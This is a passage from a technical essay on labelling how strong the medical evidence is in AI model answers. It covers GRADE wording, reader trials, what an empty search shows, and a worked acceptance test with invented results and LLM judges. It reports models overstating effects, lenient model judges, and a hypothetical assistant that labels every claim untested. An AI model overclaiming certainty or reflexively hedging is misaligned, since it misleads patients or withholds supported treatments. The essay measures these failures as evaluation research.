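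The weakest-premise rule can also be too lenient, because it ignores how many premises are doubtful. If an argument needs four independent premises and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 41%. Reviewers use a better rule to judge flaws in a trial. According to *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026), the overall judgement generally follows the most serious problem, but gets worse when several areas raise concerns.

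In other cases the rule is too strict. The evidence against putting babies to sleep on their stomachs comes from observational studies and from the fall in deaths after campaigns against the practice. Either finding could have another explanation, since parents who followed the older advice might have differed in other ways, and something else might have changed at the time of the campaigns. But separate coincidences are much less likely to have produced both.

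Suppose a claim starts with a 10% chance of being true, and each of two independent findings is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One finding raises the chance to 53%, and both raise it to 92%. Yet under Ren's rule, two arguments graded "plausible" can never make a conclusion "supported".

The findings must not share the same flaw. Observational studies of hormones and heart disease, for example, could agree with one another because women who chose hormones differed from those who didn't. A sensible compromise is to use the weakest-premise rule within each argument and raise the conclusion's grade only when several arguments have different weaknesses. A person should probably decide whether to raise the grade.

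### Grading studies automatically

Fixed rules can closely reproduce GRADE ratings once people have judged the individual studies. In *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence*, Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for study limitations, indirectness and inconsistency, and applied them to 374 treatment comparisons. The automated ratings matched the reviewers' final ratings in all 292 single-study comparisons and in 96% of the other 82.

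The design partly explains that agreement. The rules started from existing ratings of each study's bias and indirectness, and the reviewers saw the suggested rating before they decided. The results show that software can combine existing ratings of bias and indirectness, but they don't show that it can produce those ratings itself.

A more automated tool did much worse. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) compared the tool's ratings with those in 115 Cochrane reviews and found 63.2% agreement (0.44 after allowing for chance). The tool was 97% accurate on imprecision, which it judged from the number of participants, but only 73% accurate on risk of bias, which is harder to judge because it can require working out whether missing patients have distorted a result.

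Language models also have trouble judging the risk of bias in trials. In *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence* (Taneri, 2025), ChatGPT-4o identified only 53% of the trials that Cochrane authors had rated at high risk of bias. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, models matched Cochrane's overall judgement 57.5% of the time for the effect of being assigned to a treatment, and 70% for the effect of sticking to it.

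Human reviewers also disagree with each other. According to *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, the model's agreement with reviewers was well above the agreement between two human reviewers in some studies, but below the roughly 80% that the best pairs reach. These results come from older models, and newer ones may be better at spotting flaws.

*AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes GRADErater, an official tool that the GRADE Working Group is developing. The tool uses fixed rules with human oversight, and the group is still evaluating it. For now, a system should copy the grade from a current review when there is one. If it has to calculate a grade, it should say so.

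### How much searching helps

Search helps a great deal when a published page contains the answer. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which patients can get a subsidised drug. Web search raised the accuracy of all ten models tested in July 2026, to between 84% and 95%. It didn't hurt on questions where the easiest answer to find was outdated or came from another country, although Epstein had expected it to. But these questions were about rules, and a question about a treatment may have no page that settles it.

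Cochrane reviews are the closest equivalent for treatments. In *EvidenceAgentBench*, four open-weight models searched medical databases to answer 65 questions from reviews published between July and October 2026. When the model had read the relevant review, 2.3% of answers failed, compared with 29.8% when it had never retrieved it. Reading the review wasn't randomly assigned, so other differences could explain part of the gap.

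The models gave a certainty rating within one GRADE level of the review's in 96 to 98% of runs. This is a generous standard, since "moderate" counts as correct when the review's rating is "high". The models mostly found the grade in the review rather than working it out themselves. When the benchmark hid the reviews, 43 of 160 runs ended without an answer, usually because the model kept searching until it reached the limit.

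Of the answers based on the review itself, 18% stated the effect too strongly, often after correctly naming a lower certainty grade. A program could prevent many of these errors by choosing the wording based on the grade, such as "probably" for moderate certainty and "may" for low.

The order of search results also matters. An ordinary search ranks pages by how well they match the query, so "How does flecainide prevent sudden death?" is likely to return explanations of how the drug should work. *Peer-reviewed by human experts* describes a similar problem in an AI-written review, which gave minor findings the same weight as established knowledge. The paper suggests giving models information about each source, such as the study's design and size.

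A system could use this information to put the strongest evidence first. It should check that a study matches the claim's patients, treatment and outcome before ranking it by design. Otherwise, a large review of another question could rank above the one relevant trial. The system also needs to look for newer versions of the reviews it finds. In *EvidenceAgentBench*, one model read a 2020 Cochrane review whose database entry included a notice that newer reviews covered the question. The model didn't look for them and reported low certainty, although the current review found high-certainty evidence that the treatment made no difference.

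### When the search finds no trial

"No trial was found" can easily turn into "no trial exists", and then into "the treatment doesn't work". Neither conclusion follows.

A search can miss a trial for many reasons. The report may use another name for the drug, be in another language or be in a database that the system didn't search. A simple text search for "oestrogen" would miss the main report of the Women's Health Initiative, because its title uses the American spelling. The search tool may also fail and return an empty list. Professional reviewers miss studies too. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025) used AI to update 12 Cochrane reviews and found a median of two eligible studies per review that the original reviewers had probably missed.

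How much an empty search reveals depends on how likely a trial was to exist and how good the search is. If *p* is the chance that a trial exists before the search, and *s* is the chance that the search would find it, the chance that one exists after an empty search is:

*p*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*]

| Chance that a trial exists, before searching | After an empty search that finds half of trials | After an empty search that finds 95% of trials |
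|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% | 5% |
| 95% | 90% | 49% |

If a quick search finds no trials for a widely used drug, as in the bottom row, that mostly suggests the search was poor. A developer can estimate *s* by running the same kind of search on claims with known trials and counting how often it finds them.

The record should determine which statement the system may make:

| Statement | What the record must contain |
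|---|---|
| "This search found no trial" | The queries, databases and date, and confirmation that the search ran without errors |
| "There is probably no published trial" | Searches of several databases under all common names, a check of reference lists, and a test showing that the method finds known trials |
| "There is probably no trial at all" | All of the above, plus searches of trial registries for unfinished and unpublished trials |
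| "Trials have not settled the question" | At least one trial that measured the outcome, with results too uncertain to show whether the treatment helps |
| "The treatment does not help enough to matter" | Trials that measured the outcome and rule out a worthwhile benefit, with few serious flaws |

No search can prove that a trial doesn't exist, since someone may have run one without registering or publishing it. The system should therefore use the label "never tested" only after a thorough search. After a quick search, it should write "no trial found" and give the date of the search.

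Even when the system finds a trial, it can mistake an uncertain result for evidence of no effect. Imagine two trials of drugs meant to prevent deaths:

| | Deaths on drug | Deaths on placebo | Ratio of death rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial | 8 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.80 (0.33 to 1.94) |
| Large trial | 990 of 10,000 | 1,000 of 10,000 | 0.99 (0.91 to 1.08) |

"No significant difference" would be an accurate summary of both trials. But the small trial is compatible with the drug preventing two-thirds of deaths or nearly doubling them, so the claim that the drug saves lives is "unsettled". The large trial makes a reduction in deaths of more than about 9% unlikely, so the claim has "failed" if patients would want a reduction of at least 15%.

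Models often fail to distinguish plausible claims from tested ones. In *EvidenceAgentBench*, 202 answers were worded too strongly for the certainty of the evidence, and 92 of them stated without qualification that a treatment made little or no difference. One answer called the evidence high-certainty when the review described the effect as very uncertain. Epstein found a related problem in five questions about immunisation where the guideline gives no instruction. Without search, the models gave an instruction anyway in 82% of their answers.

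The worst version of this error is to count a lack of results as evidence against a treatment. A program can prevent this by allowing the label "failed" only when the record contains at least one study that measured the outcome.

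## Wording the label so that readers use it

A program can match an answer's wording to the grade of the evidence, but this helps only if readers notice and understand the wording. Experiments suggest that readers judge the evidence better when a plain sentence tells them how much is known, though many still misjudge it. There is less research on how to describe a mechanism without making it too persuasive.

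### The verbs developed for GRADE

GRADE's plain wording expresses certainty mainly through the verb. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2019), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, set out the current version, which Cochrane has adopted, according to *There is life beyond the statistical significance*. For a treatment meant to prevent strokes, it works like this:

| Certainty | If the treatment seems to help | If it seems to make no real difference |
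|---|---|---|
| High | It reduces strokes | It results in little to no difference in strokes |
| Moderate | It probably reduces strokes | It probably results in little to no difference in strokes |
| Low | It may reduce strokes | It may result in little to no difference in strokes |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain |

Reviewers can add "slightly" or "a large reduction" to show the size of the effect, which they should judge from absolute numbers. For example, a treatment that cuts hip fractures by 16% prevents about 3 fractures per 1,000 people if 20 would have had one without it, and 32 if 200 would have.

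The group chose these phrases through workshops and a survey of people who write or use systematic reviews. Of the 110 people who answered, 72% were methodologists and only 13% were mainly readers of reviews. Half rejected "appears" as a sign of low certainty, partly because it sounded supernatural, and the group dropped it. It kept "may", although some respondents said it could also mean "may not". The survey shows that most specialists find the wording acceptable, but it didn't test whether patients understand it.

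Like GRADE's levels, the verbs don't indicate what kind of support a claim has. Because the wording follows the best estimate, it can also hide how little the trials have settled. Santesso and colleagues imagine a treatment that raises quality of life by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.2, where 1 point is enough to matter. With low certainty, they would write that it "may increase" quality of life. If the estimate were 0.3, with an interval from −1.8 to 2.3, they would write "may have little to no effect". The two sentences sound quite different, but both claims are "unsettled" under the labels used here, because each result is compatible with harm and with a worthwhile benefit.

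The verbs are meaningful only if someone has graded the evidence. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of reviews, used them only for graded results and otherwise reported just the statistical difference. An assistant that writes "probably" out of habit implies that someone has graded the evidence when no one has.

### Testing the wording on readers

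*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials of wording, one in the United States and one in Norway. Participants read a summary of a study on whether wearing glasses helps prevent COVID-19. One version described the certainty of the evidence in GRADE's terms, with its symbol, another used everyday phrases such as "not very confident", and a third did not explicitly state the certainty. Half of the summaries also gave a margin of error.

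The researchers then asked how sure readers were about the effect of glasses. The correct answer, out of four, was "mixed but more unsure than sure". They also asked whether readers agreed that not enough is known to be sure, which was true. These are the results for the summaries without a margin of error:

| Version | Right level of certainty: US | Right level of certainty: Norway | Agreed that not enough is known: US | Agreed that not enough is known: Norway |
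|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit statement | 21% | 42% | 67% | 81% |
| GRADE terms | 33% | 42% | 80% | 79% |
| Everyday phrases | 37% | 53% | 89% | 82% |

Across both countries, everyday phrases raised the odds of choosing the right level of certainty (odds ratio 1.82, 95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.88). The results for GRADE's terms were inconclusive. The difference between the two could be due to chance, so these results don't show that everyday phrases are better than GRADE's terms.

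The version with no explicit statement of certainty still seems to have used GRADE's wording, for example that glasses "probably" don't cause important harms. Yet only 21% of its American readers chose the right level of certainty about the benefit, when guessing would give 25%. The wording alone may therefore help ordinary readers very little, and an assistant should add a sentence stating directly how sure anyone can be.

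The trials covered one small, uncertain effect. The researchers also excluded about a quarter of the American participants after assigning them to a version, mostly because their answers failed quality checks. But the wording changed what some people intended to do. In Norway, 23% of those who read no explicit statement said they would probably wear or recommend glasses during a surge in cases. Among those who read everyday phrases, the share was about 19 points lower.

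An explicit warning can also correct readers who wrongly assume the evidence is good. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, showed 2,140 Americans an infographic about eye protection and COVID-19. Those told the evidence was low quality trusted it less, and thought eye protection less effective, than those told nothing about its quality. The differences were small, at about a quarter and a fifth of a standard deviation. Holst and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people assume evidence is good unless told otherwise.

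### Languages that mark the source

English speakers can make a claim without indicating how they know it. In many other languages, grammatical endings or particles called evidential markers show whether the speaker saw something, inferred it or heard it from someone else. Turkish has two past-tense endings that roughly do this. "Ahmet Ali'yi gördü" means that Ahmet saw Ali, and suggests that the speaker witnessed it. "Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş" says the same but suggests that the speaker worked it out or heard about it.

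These endings would not be enough for a Turkish-speaking assistant to label medical claims, because the second ending covers both inference and hearsay. The assistant could use it for a conclusion drawn from a mechanism or for a result read in a trial report.

Turkish speakers also use the endings to show how far they trust a source. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water…" and "According to the lady next door, the water…". The information was secondhand in both cases, so if the endings marked only the kind of source, people should have used the same mix of endings for both. But among answers with one of the two endings, people used the "witnessed" ending 68% of the time after trustworthy sources and 52% after doubtful ones. The endings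 therefore convey both the kind of evidence and its strength, as most evidence scales do.

Karakaş and Şimşek also tested ten open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and conclude that there is a clear gap between people and models. When the models chose between the two endings, most picked the expected one 50 to 58% of the time, and no model's response to trust was statistically significant after correcting for the number of models. But people would score only 58% by the same measure. A version of Gemma 2 9B adapted to Turkish also scored 58%, and its choices shifted by 16 points between trustworthy and doubtful sources, about as much as people's did. The stronger evidence for a gap is that Gemma's shift shrank to 7 and 2 points with two other prompts. The study included no leading commercial model.

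Models respond to some English markers of a claim's source, which matters because one model's answer is often another model's input. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open-weight models on false statements, such as that London is the capital of France, written in 19 styles. The models were more likely to treat a statement as true if it cited an authority, and less likely if it used "might" or was presented as somebody's belief. Labeling a claim as weakly supported could therefore make the next model more careful, but naming a respected source could make a false claim more convincing.

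### What explanations do to trust

Assistants usually explain their answers, and readers who can't check an answer may judge it by the explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian entrance exam. They recruited 125 high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, and split them into five groups of 25. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

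| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted, all answers | Accepted, right answers | Accepted, wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Model's full reasoning | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

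The figures from Palod and colleagues don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided version really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants who saw the full reasoning were correct just as often as those who saw the two-sided version, at 60.4%. Participants also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones with the summary than with no explanation.

The paper also says that one-sided explanations increased false trust, which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But that share was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for one-sided explanations and 40.9% for two-sided ones. In a footnote, the paper suggests that the figure for no explanation was high because participants knew too little to judge a bare answer.

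The paper reports no significance tests, and with about 200 judgments in each group, a difference between two of these percentages could easily be off by ten points. Even the rise in acceptance from 57.3% to 66.0% could be chance. A 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues cite, makes that rise more believable. It found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

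If the differences are real, the choice between the two-sided version and the full reasoning depends on whether it is worse to accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. For every 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people who saw both sides accepted about seven fewer of each than people who saw the full reasoning. The two-sided version is therefore better if acting on a wrong answer could injure someone, and the full reasoning is better if the treatment is safe and the illness is dangerous.

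The arguments against an answer were also rather artificial. Palod and colleagues asked a model to write them for every answer, including the right ones. The case against one correct solution consisted of mistakes that someone might have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half. A missing trial is a fact about the evidence, so it should be more useful to a reader than an objection invented because the model had to write one.

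Readers' own ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped. Participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the model reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the full reasoning, even though a different model had written the argument afterwards. They accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly when they found the full reasoning helpful, but accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly when they didn't. A developer who chooses the wording users like best could therefore make them less careful.

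Mark Steyvers and colleagues, whom Palod and colleagues also cite, compared models' confidence with readers' impressions in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025). When people read the models' usual explanations, they thought the answers were more accurate than they were. So even a well-calibrated model can mislead people if its explanations don't convey its uncertainty. Showing a confidence score may not be enough, since another study that Palod and colleagues cite found that such scores made people's trust more appropriate but didn't make their decisions more accurate.

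### Showing the evidence for every claim

A more thorough approach is to show readers the evidence behind each claim. PaperTrail, an interface for questions about scientific papers, splits an answer into claims, matches them to passages in the papers, and marks claims that have no support. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) compared the interface with ordinary source citations. Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA used each system to edit a model-written draft about Mars missions.

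| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the draft (1 means no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail made people trust the model less, but they kept about as much of its text. Over half of them mentioned a lack of time. They had been told to spend about 20 minutes on each task, and the system was slow. One found it cluttered on a small laptop screen. The study is too small to rule out a modest change in editing, and its measure counts changed words but doesn't assess whether the changes corrected errors.

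The result is still a reason not to judge labels by whether they make readers more sceptical. A patient might distrust an answer about a supplement and buy the supplement anyway. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest showing a simple cue by default and giving the details on request. For a medical answer, the cue could be one sentence about the missing trial, with a link to the search record.

### One answer, three ways

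Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a supplement will protect their memory. In this invented example, trials have found that the supplement lowers a marker of inflammation in the blood, and a thorough search has found no trial that measured memory. The label is "surrogate outcome, never tested, very low". Here are three ways to write the answer:

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Mechanism first | Inflammation can damage brain cells over time. This supplement lowers inflammation, so it may help to protect your memory. |
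| Label first | Surrogate outcome, never tested, very low certainty. This supplement lowers a marker of inflammation in the blood. |
| Mechanism with the missing trial stated | This supplement lowers a marker of inflammation in the blood, which might help your memory. But no trial has measured memory in people who take it, so nobody knows whether it works. |

The evidence is fairly strong that the mechanism-first version is the worst. It gives a one-sided explanation, and its only hedge is "may", which conveyed very little to many readers in the glasses trials. Someone who knows GRADE's wording would also read "may help" as low certainty and assume someone had measured memory.

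The evidence weakly favours the version that mentions the missing trial over the label-first version. Everyday phrases did slightly better than GRADE's terms, and "surrogate outcome" is at least as technical as anything in those summaries. But the label-first version gives less space to the mechanism, so it might be less persuasive. None of these studies compared answers like these or tested whether the missing trial should come before the mechanism. Mentioning the missing trial first seems sensible because some people will stop reading after one sentence.

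Researchers could test the wording directly by assigning each reader one version at random and asking whether anyone has measured the supplement's effect on memory. If 37% answer correctly with one version and 50% with another, about 225 readers per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test should include well-tested treatments too, because wording that makes people doubt everything would otherwise look like a success.

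### The case against labelling everything

People reasonably stop reading warnings that appear everywhere. Suppose an assistant makes 100 claims, half of them untested. If it adds a warning to all 50 untested claims and to 45 of the tested ones, a claim with a warning has a 53% chance of being untested, barely above the 50% chance for any claim. If it warns about 45 untested claims and only 5 tested ones, the chance is 90%. Santesso and colleagues also caution that applying their phrases automatically can produce a list of monotonous statements.

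Too many hedges can also make readers too doubtful. In the glasses trials, adding a margin of error to the everyday phrases cut the share of readers who chose the right level of certainty from 37% to 28% in the United States and from 53% to 37% in Norway. More readers chose "very unsure" instead. Only 27% of all readers who saw a margin of error interpreted it correctly.

Labelling only weak claims may make the unlabelled ones look tested, especially if readers already assume that evidence is good unless someone says otherwise. The assistant might have left a claim unlabelled because it is well supported, because the search failed or because nobody checked it.

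Putting the label into the sentence solves part of this problem. An assistant can write "In large trials, aspirin soon after this kind of stroke reduced deaths", which gives the evidence without adding a warning. It can say in every treatment claim whether anyone has measured the outcome, and the wording will still vary with the evidence. Background facts, such as where the liver is, don't need a label. One label can also cover several claims, as in "Nobody has tested any of these three supplements for memory".

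Repetition may be less of a problem than it seems. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple disclaimers that stayed on the screen worked, although a short experiment can't show what happens after months of use. The chatbots in the *BMJ Open* audit added few caveats, so too little warning was the more common fault, at least in early 2025.

If an assistant usually labels treatment claims correctly, readers will learn to rely on the labels, and a claim wrongly labelled "in large trials" will then mislead them more than an unlabelled one would. An assistant that hasn't checked a claim should therefore write "I haven't checked whether anyone has tested this". But readers will stop noticing this label if it appears in every answer.

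## Deciding whether an assistant passes: a worked example

Before relying on an assistant's labels, a developer or hospital can run an acceptance test with a pass mark set in advance. This example follows one such test. The assistant's results are invented, but the studies cited are real.

### The claims and the results

The test has 400 claims that a treatment works. For 200 of them, randomised trials measured the outcome and support the claim. The other 200 rest only on mechanism, and a thorough search found no trials. Two people labelled each claim independently, then resolved any disagreements.

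The claims cover 40 topics, with five of each kind per topic, and all are written in the same style. Without this matching, the assistant could guess many labels from the wording, as classifiers did with the graded claims described earlier.

Every claim comes with a short rationale. For 50 tested claims and 50 untested ones, a skilled writer made the rationale as persuasive as possible without mentioning a trial. If only the untested claims had persuasive rationales, an assistant could pass by treating persuasive writing as a sign that a claim is untested.

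The assistant answers a question about each claim as it normally would, with its usual search tools. Readers who don't know the correct label decide whether the answer presents the claim as demonstrated (short for "trial outcome, supported"), as untested, or as neither.

| True label (invented results) | Presented as demonstrated | Presented as untested | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial outcome, supported | 180 | 14 | 6 | 200 |
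| Mechanism only, never tested | 12 | 176 | 12 | 200 |

The assistant presents 12 of the 200 mechanism-only claims as demonstrated, an overclaim rate of 6%. It presents 14 of the 200 trial-backed claims as untested, an underclaim rate of 7%. An overclaim could persuade someone to take an untested drug, and about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval. An underclaim could persuade someone to refuse aspirin after a stroke.

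Eight of the 12 overclaims were about the 50 untested claims with persuasive rationales (16%). Four were about the other 150 (just under 3%). The overall rate of 6% therefore depends on how many persuasive rationales the test includes, so the developer should report both rates.

### How precise the 6% is

Another 200 claims of the same kind would probably produce a slightly different number of overclaims. For small tests, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. If *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of claims, the 95% Wilson interval is:

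[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The Wilson interval here is (0.0696 ± 0.0343) ÷ 1.0192, or about 3.5% to 10.2%. The more familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 2.7% to 9.3%. When an assistant makes no errors in 200 claims, the familiar formula gives 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the assistant is certain never to make one. The Wilson interval in that case goes up to 1.9%.

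Both formulas assume that the assistant's errors are independent. But an assistant that wrongly believes trials have proved the value of antioxidants may get all five untested antioxidant claims wrong. Five errors from one misconception provide less information than five independent errors. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for related errors on a reading test with many questions about each passage made the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) 3.05 times as large.

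Survey statisticians have a simple correction, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models. If each topic has *m* claims and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same topic, the number of claims should be divided by 1 + ρ(*m* − 1). With five claims per topic, putting the reduced number into the Wilson formula gives these approximate intervals:

| Correlation within a topic | Independent claims that 200 are worth | 95% interval for the overclaim rate |
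|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| 0.25 | 100 | 2.8% to 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 67 | 2.4% to 14.4% |
| 1 | 40 | 1.8% to 17.9% |

The developer has to estimate the correlation from the results, and 40 topics are barely enough for that. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for this kind of correction. Adding topics helps more than adding claims to each topic. With 200 unrelated topics and one untested claim on each, the interval would be 3.5% to 10.2% again.

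### Why the pass mark depends on the use

A user who reads that a treatment is "demonstrated" wants to know how often that label is right. This depends on the share of claims that trials support, as well as on the assistant. Suppose users ask about 1,000 claims, and trials support 300 of them. The assistant recognises 90% of these, so it correctly calls 270 demonstrated. It also calls 6% of the 700 untested claims demonstrated, which adds 42 wrong labels. The label is right in 270 of 312 cases, or 87%. If trials support only 100 of the claims, the same assistant gives 90 correct labels and 54 wrong ones, so the label is right 63% of the time.

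| Share of claims that trials support | Label right if the overclaim rate is 6% | Label right if it is 10.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 94% | 90% |
| 30% | 87% | 79% |
| 10% | 63% | 50% |

The same assistant could therefore be useful to a heart specialist, who mostly asks about well-studied drugs, but mislead someone who asks about supplements. A real test would also need claims that trials have refuted, which this example leaves out.

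A developer can work backwards from how reliable the label has to be. If *r* is the share of supported claims that the assistant recognises, *s* the share of users' claims that trials support and *t* how often the label must be right, the highest acceptable overclaim rate is:

*r* × *s*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − *t*)/*t*

A cautious rule is to pass the assistant only if the whole interval is below this limit.

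| Use (invented) | Trials support | Label must be right | Highest acceptable overclaim rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool for researchers who will read the trials | 50% | 80% | 22.5% | Pass |
| Reference tool for doctors | 30% | 90% | 4.3% | Fail |
| Chatbot for questions about supplements | 10% | 95% | 0.5% | Fail |

The research tool passes even if errors on a topic always occur together. No assistant could pass as a supplement chatbot on this test, because even a perfect score leaves an upper limit of 1.9%. Passing would require about 730 independent untested claims with no overclaims.

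### An assistant that hedges everything

A second assistant might present every claim as untested. It would never overclaim, so it would pass a test that counted only overclaims. Measuring accuracy would not reliably catch the problem either. Where trials support 10% of the claims, this assistant is right 90% of the time without looking at any evidence, while the first assistant is right 88% of the time.

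A better measure is the share of supported claims that the assistant recognises minus its overclaim rate. Statisticians call this Youden's J.

| Assistant | Recognises supported claims | Overclaims | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one in the test | 90% | 6% | 84 points |
| Calls everything untested | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Writes "may help" about everything | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Calls everything demonstrated | 100% | 100% | 0 |

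J doesn't change with the mix of claims, and it is about zero for any assistant whose labels ignore the evidence. But it weights a missed treatment and an overclaim equally, so the developer still needs a separate limit for each.

### Three checks on a good score

The tester gives the assistant 50 reports of trials in which a made-up drug reduced deaths, then changes the outcome in each report from deaths to a blood marker. In all 50 cases, the assistant should stop presenting the drug's effect on deaths as demonstrated. If it stops in only 35, its other labels probably reflect that there was a trial rather than what the trial measured. Asking the assistant whether it noticed the change isn't enough, as the binder scenarios showed.

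*HypoKG* (2026) applied a similar check to models that write biomedical hypotheses. Shuffling the evidence lowered the scores of Qwen3-235B's hypotheses by 1.1 and 0.8 points on two criteria, but lowered those of BioMistral-7B's by 0.2 points or less. A small drop suggests that the hypotheses depended little on the evidence, although BioMistral-7B's scores also started lower and had less room to fall.

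One test is to remove the rationales and have the assistant label the claims again. The labels should stay the same, because the evidence hasn't changed. Suppose the number of overclaims falls from 12 to 5. At least seven labels have changed, and the rationales are the likely cause unless the assistant's answers vary that much between identical runs.

An accuracy score can miss this problem. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images. Adding a plain explanation cut the share of wrong answers that the models rejected from 42% to 30%. It also cut the share of right answers they rejected from 23% to 13%, so accuracy fell by less than two points. The models became more likely to accept any answer, but their ability to tell right from wrong did not clearly change. Gemini 3.1 Pro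 and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers when an explanation was added. Deliberately persuasive explanations had no more effect on average than plain ones, so a tester should remove plain explanations too.

Vladika and colleagues cite research showing that 20 to 30% of Cochrane reviews change their conclusions over time, so the tester could also test the assistant on 50 claims that were untested a year ago and that a trial has since supported. If the assistant presents only 30 of them as demonstrated, it recognises 60% of the supported claims, compared with 90% in the main test.

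A design that Zeng and colleagues used for guidelines can help find the cause of a wrong answer. The tester asks about each claim first with no extra information, then with the old label, and then with both the old label and the new evidence. If the assistant gets the claim right only when it has the new evidence, the developer should improve its search. If it still gets the claim wrong with that evidence, better search won't help.

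### Using a second model as judge

People can read 400 answers once, but repeating this after every update is expensive, so many developers use a second model as a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of such judges. In the 13 studies it compared, judges agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of items, with a median of 83%. In ten studies that corrected for chance, median agreement was 0.78 out of 1. Agreement can depend heavily on how the expert reference is defined. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%.

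Newer judges sometimes match experts. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), an automated grader's agreement with the majority of three doctors was 0.86, while individual doctors averaged 0.81 in a similar comparison. *InsightPro* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to score research ideas. The model's scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.59, compared with 0.57 between the experts, but the model did not match them on scientific soundness.

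Good results on one task don't guarantee good results on another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 on five kinds of medical answer, and none matched doctors on all five. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini agreed with the doctors 68% of the time, GPT-5 30% and Claude 28%. Training a smaller model on 2 to 46 doctor-scored cases per task improved its agreement by 4 to 15 points.

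In the acceptance test, a judge could do two jobs: decide which label an answer conveys, or decide which label the claim deserves. Deciding what a claim deserves is harder because it means assessing the studies:

- Lin, Di and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, built a system that matched the certainty ratings in British guidelines 86% of the time with experts involved. A fully automated version, which also used just one model, GPT-4.1, matched 69%.
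- Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, compared four models from early 2025 with published ratings. On the newer of two rating tools, agreement was between 0.06 and 0.13. Trained people typically reach only 0.15 to 0.20.
- In *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026), models agreed completely with people about standard formatting. On how a study handled patients who dropped out, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the senior reviewer less often than chance would predict.

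People should therefore set the true labels, and a judge should at most read the answers. But judges may be too lenient when reading answers, too. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) removed half of the user's last message and asked judges whether the reply showed appropriate uncertainty. Four judges each approved between 66% and 84% of 50 replies, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the replies that all four judges had approved.

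GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies as overconfident, while judges from three other companies rated 30% of them that way. Some of this gap arises because GPT-5.5 is lenient towards every model. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference, but using a judge from another company is a simple precaution.

If people have checked a sample of a judge's decisions, the developer can correct the overclaim rate it reports. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula:

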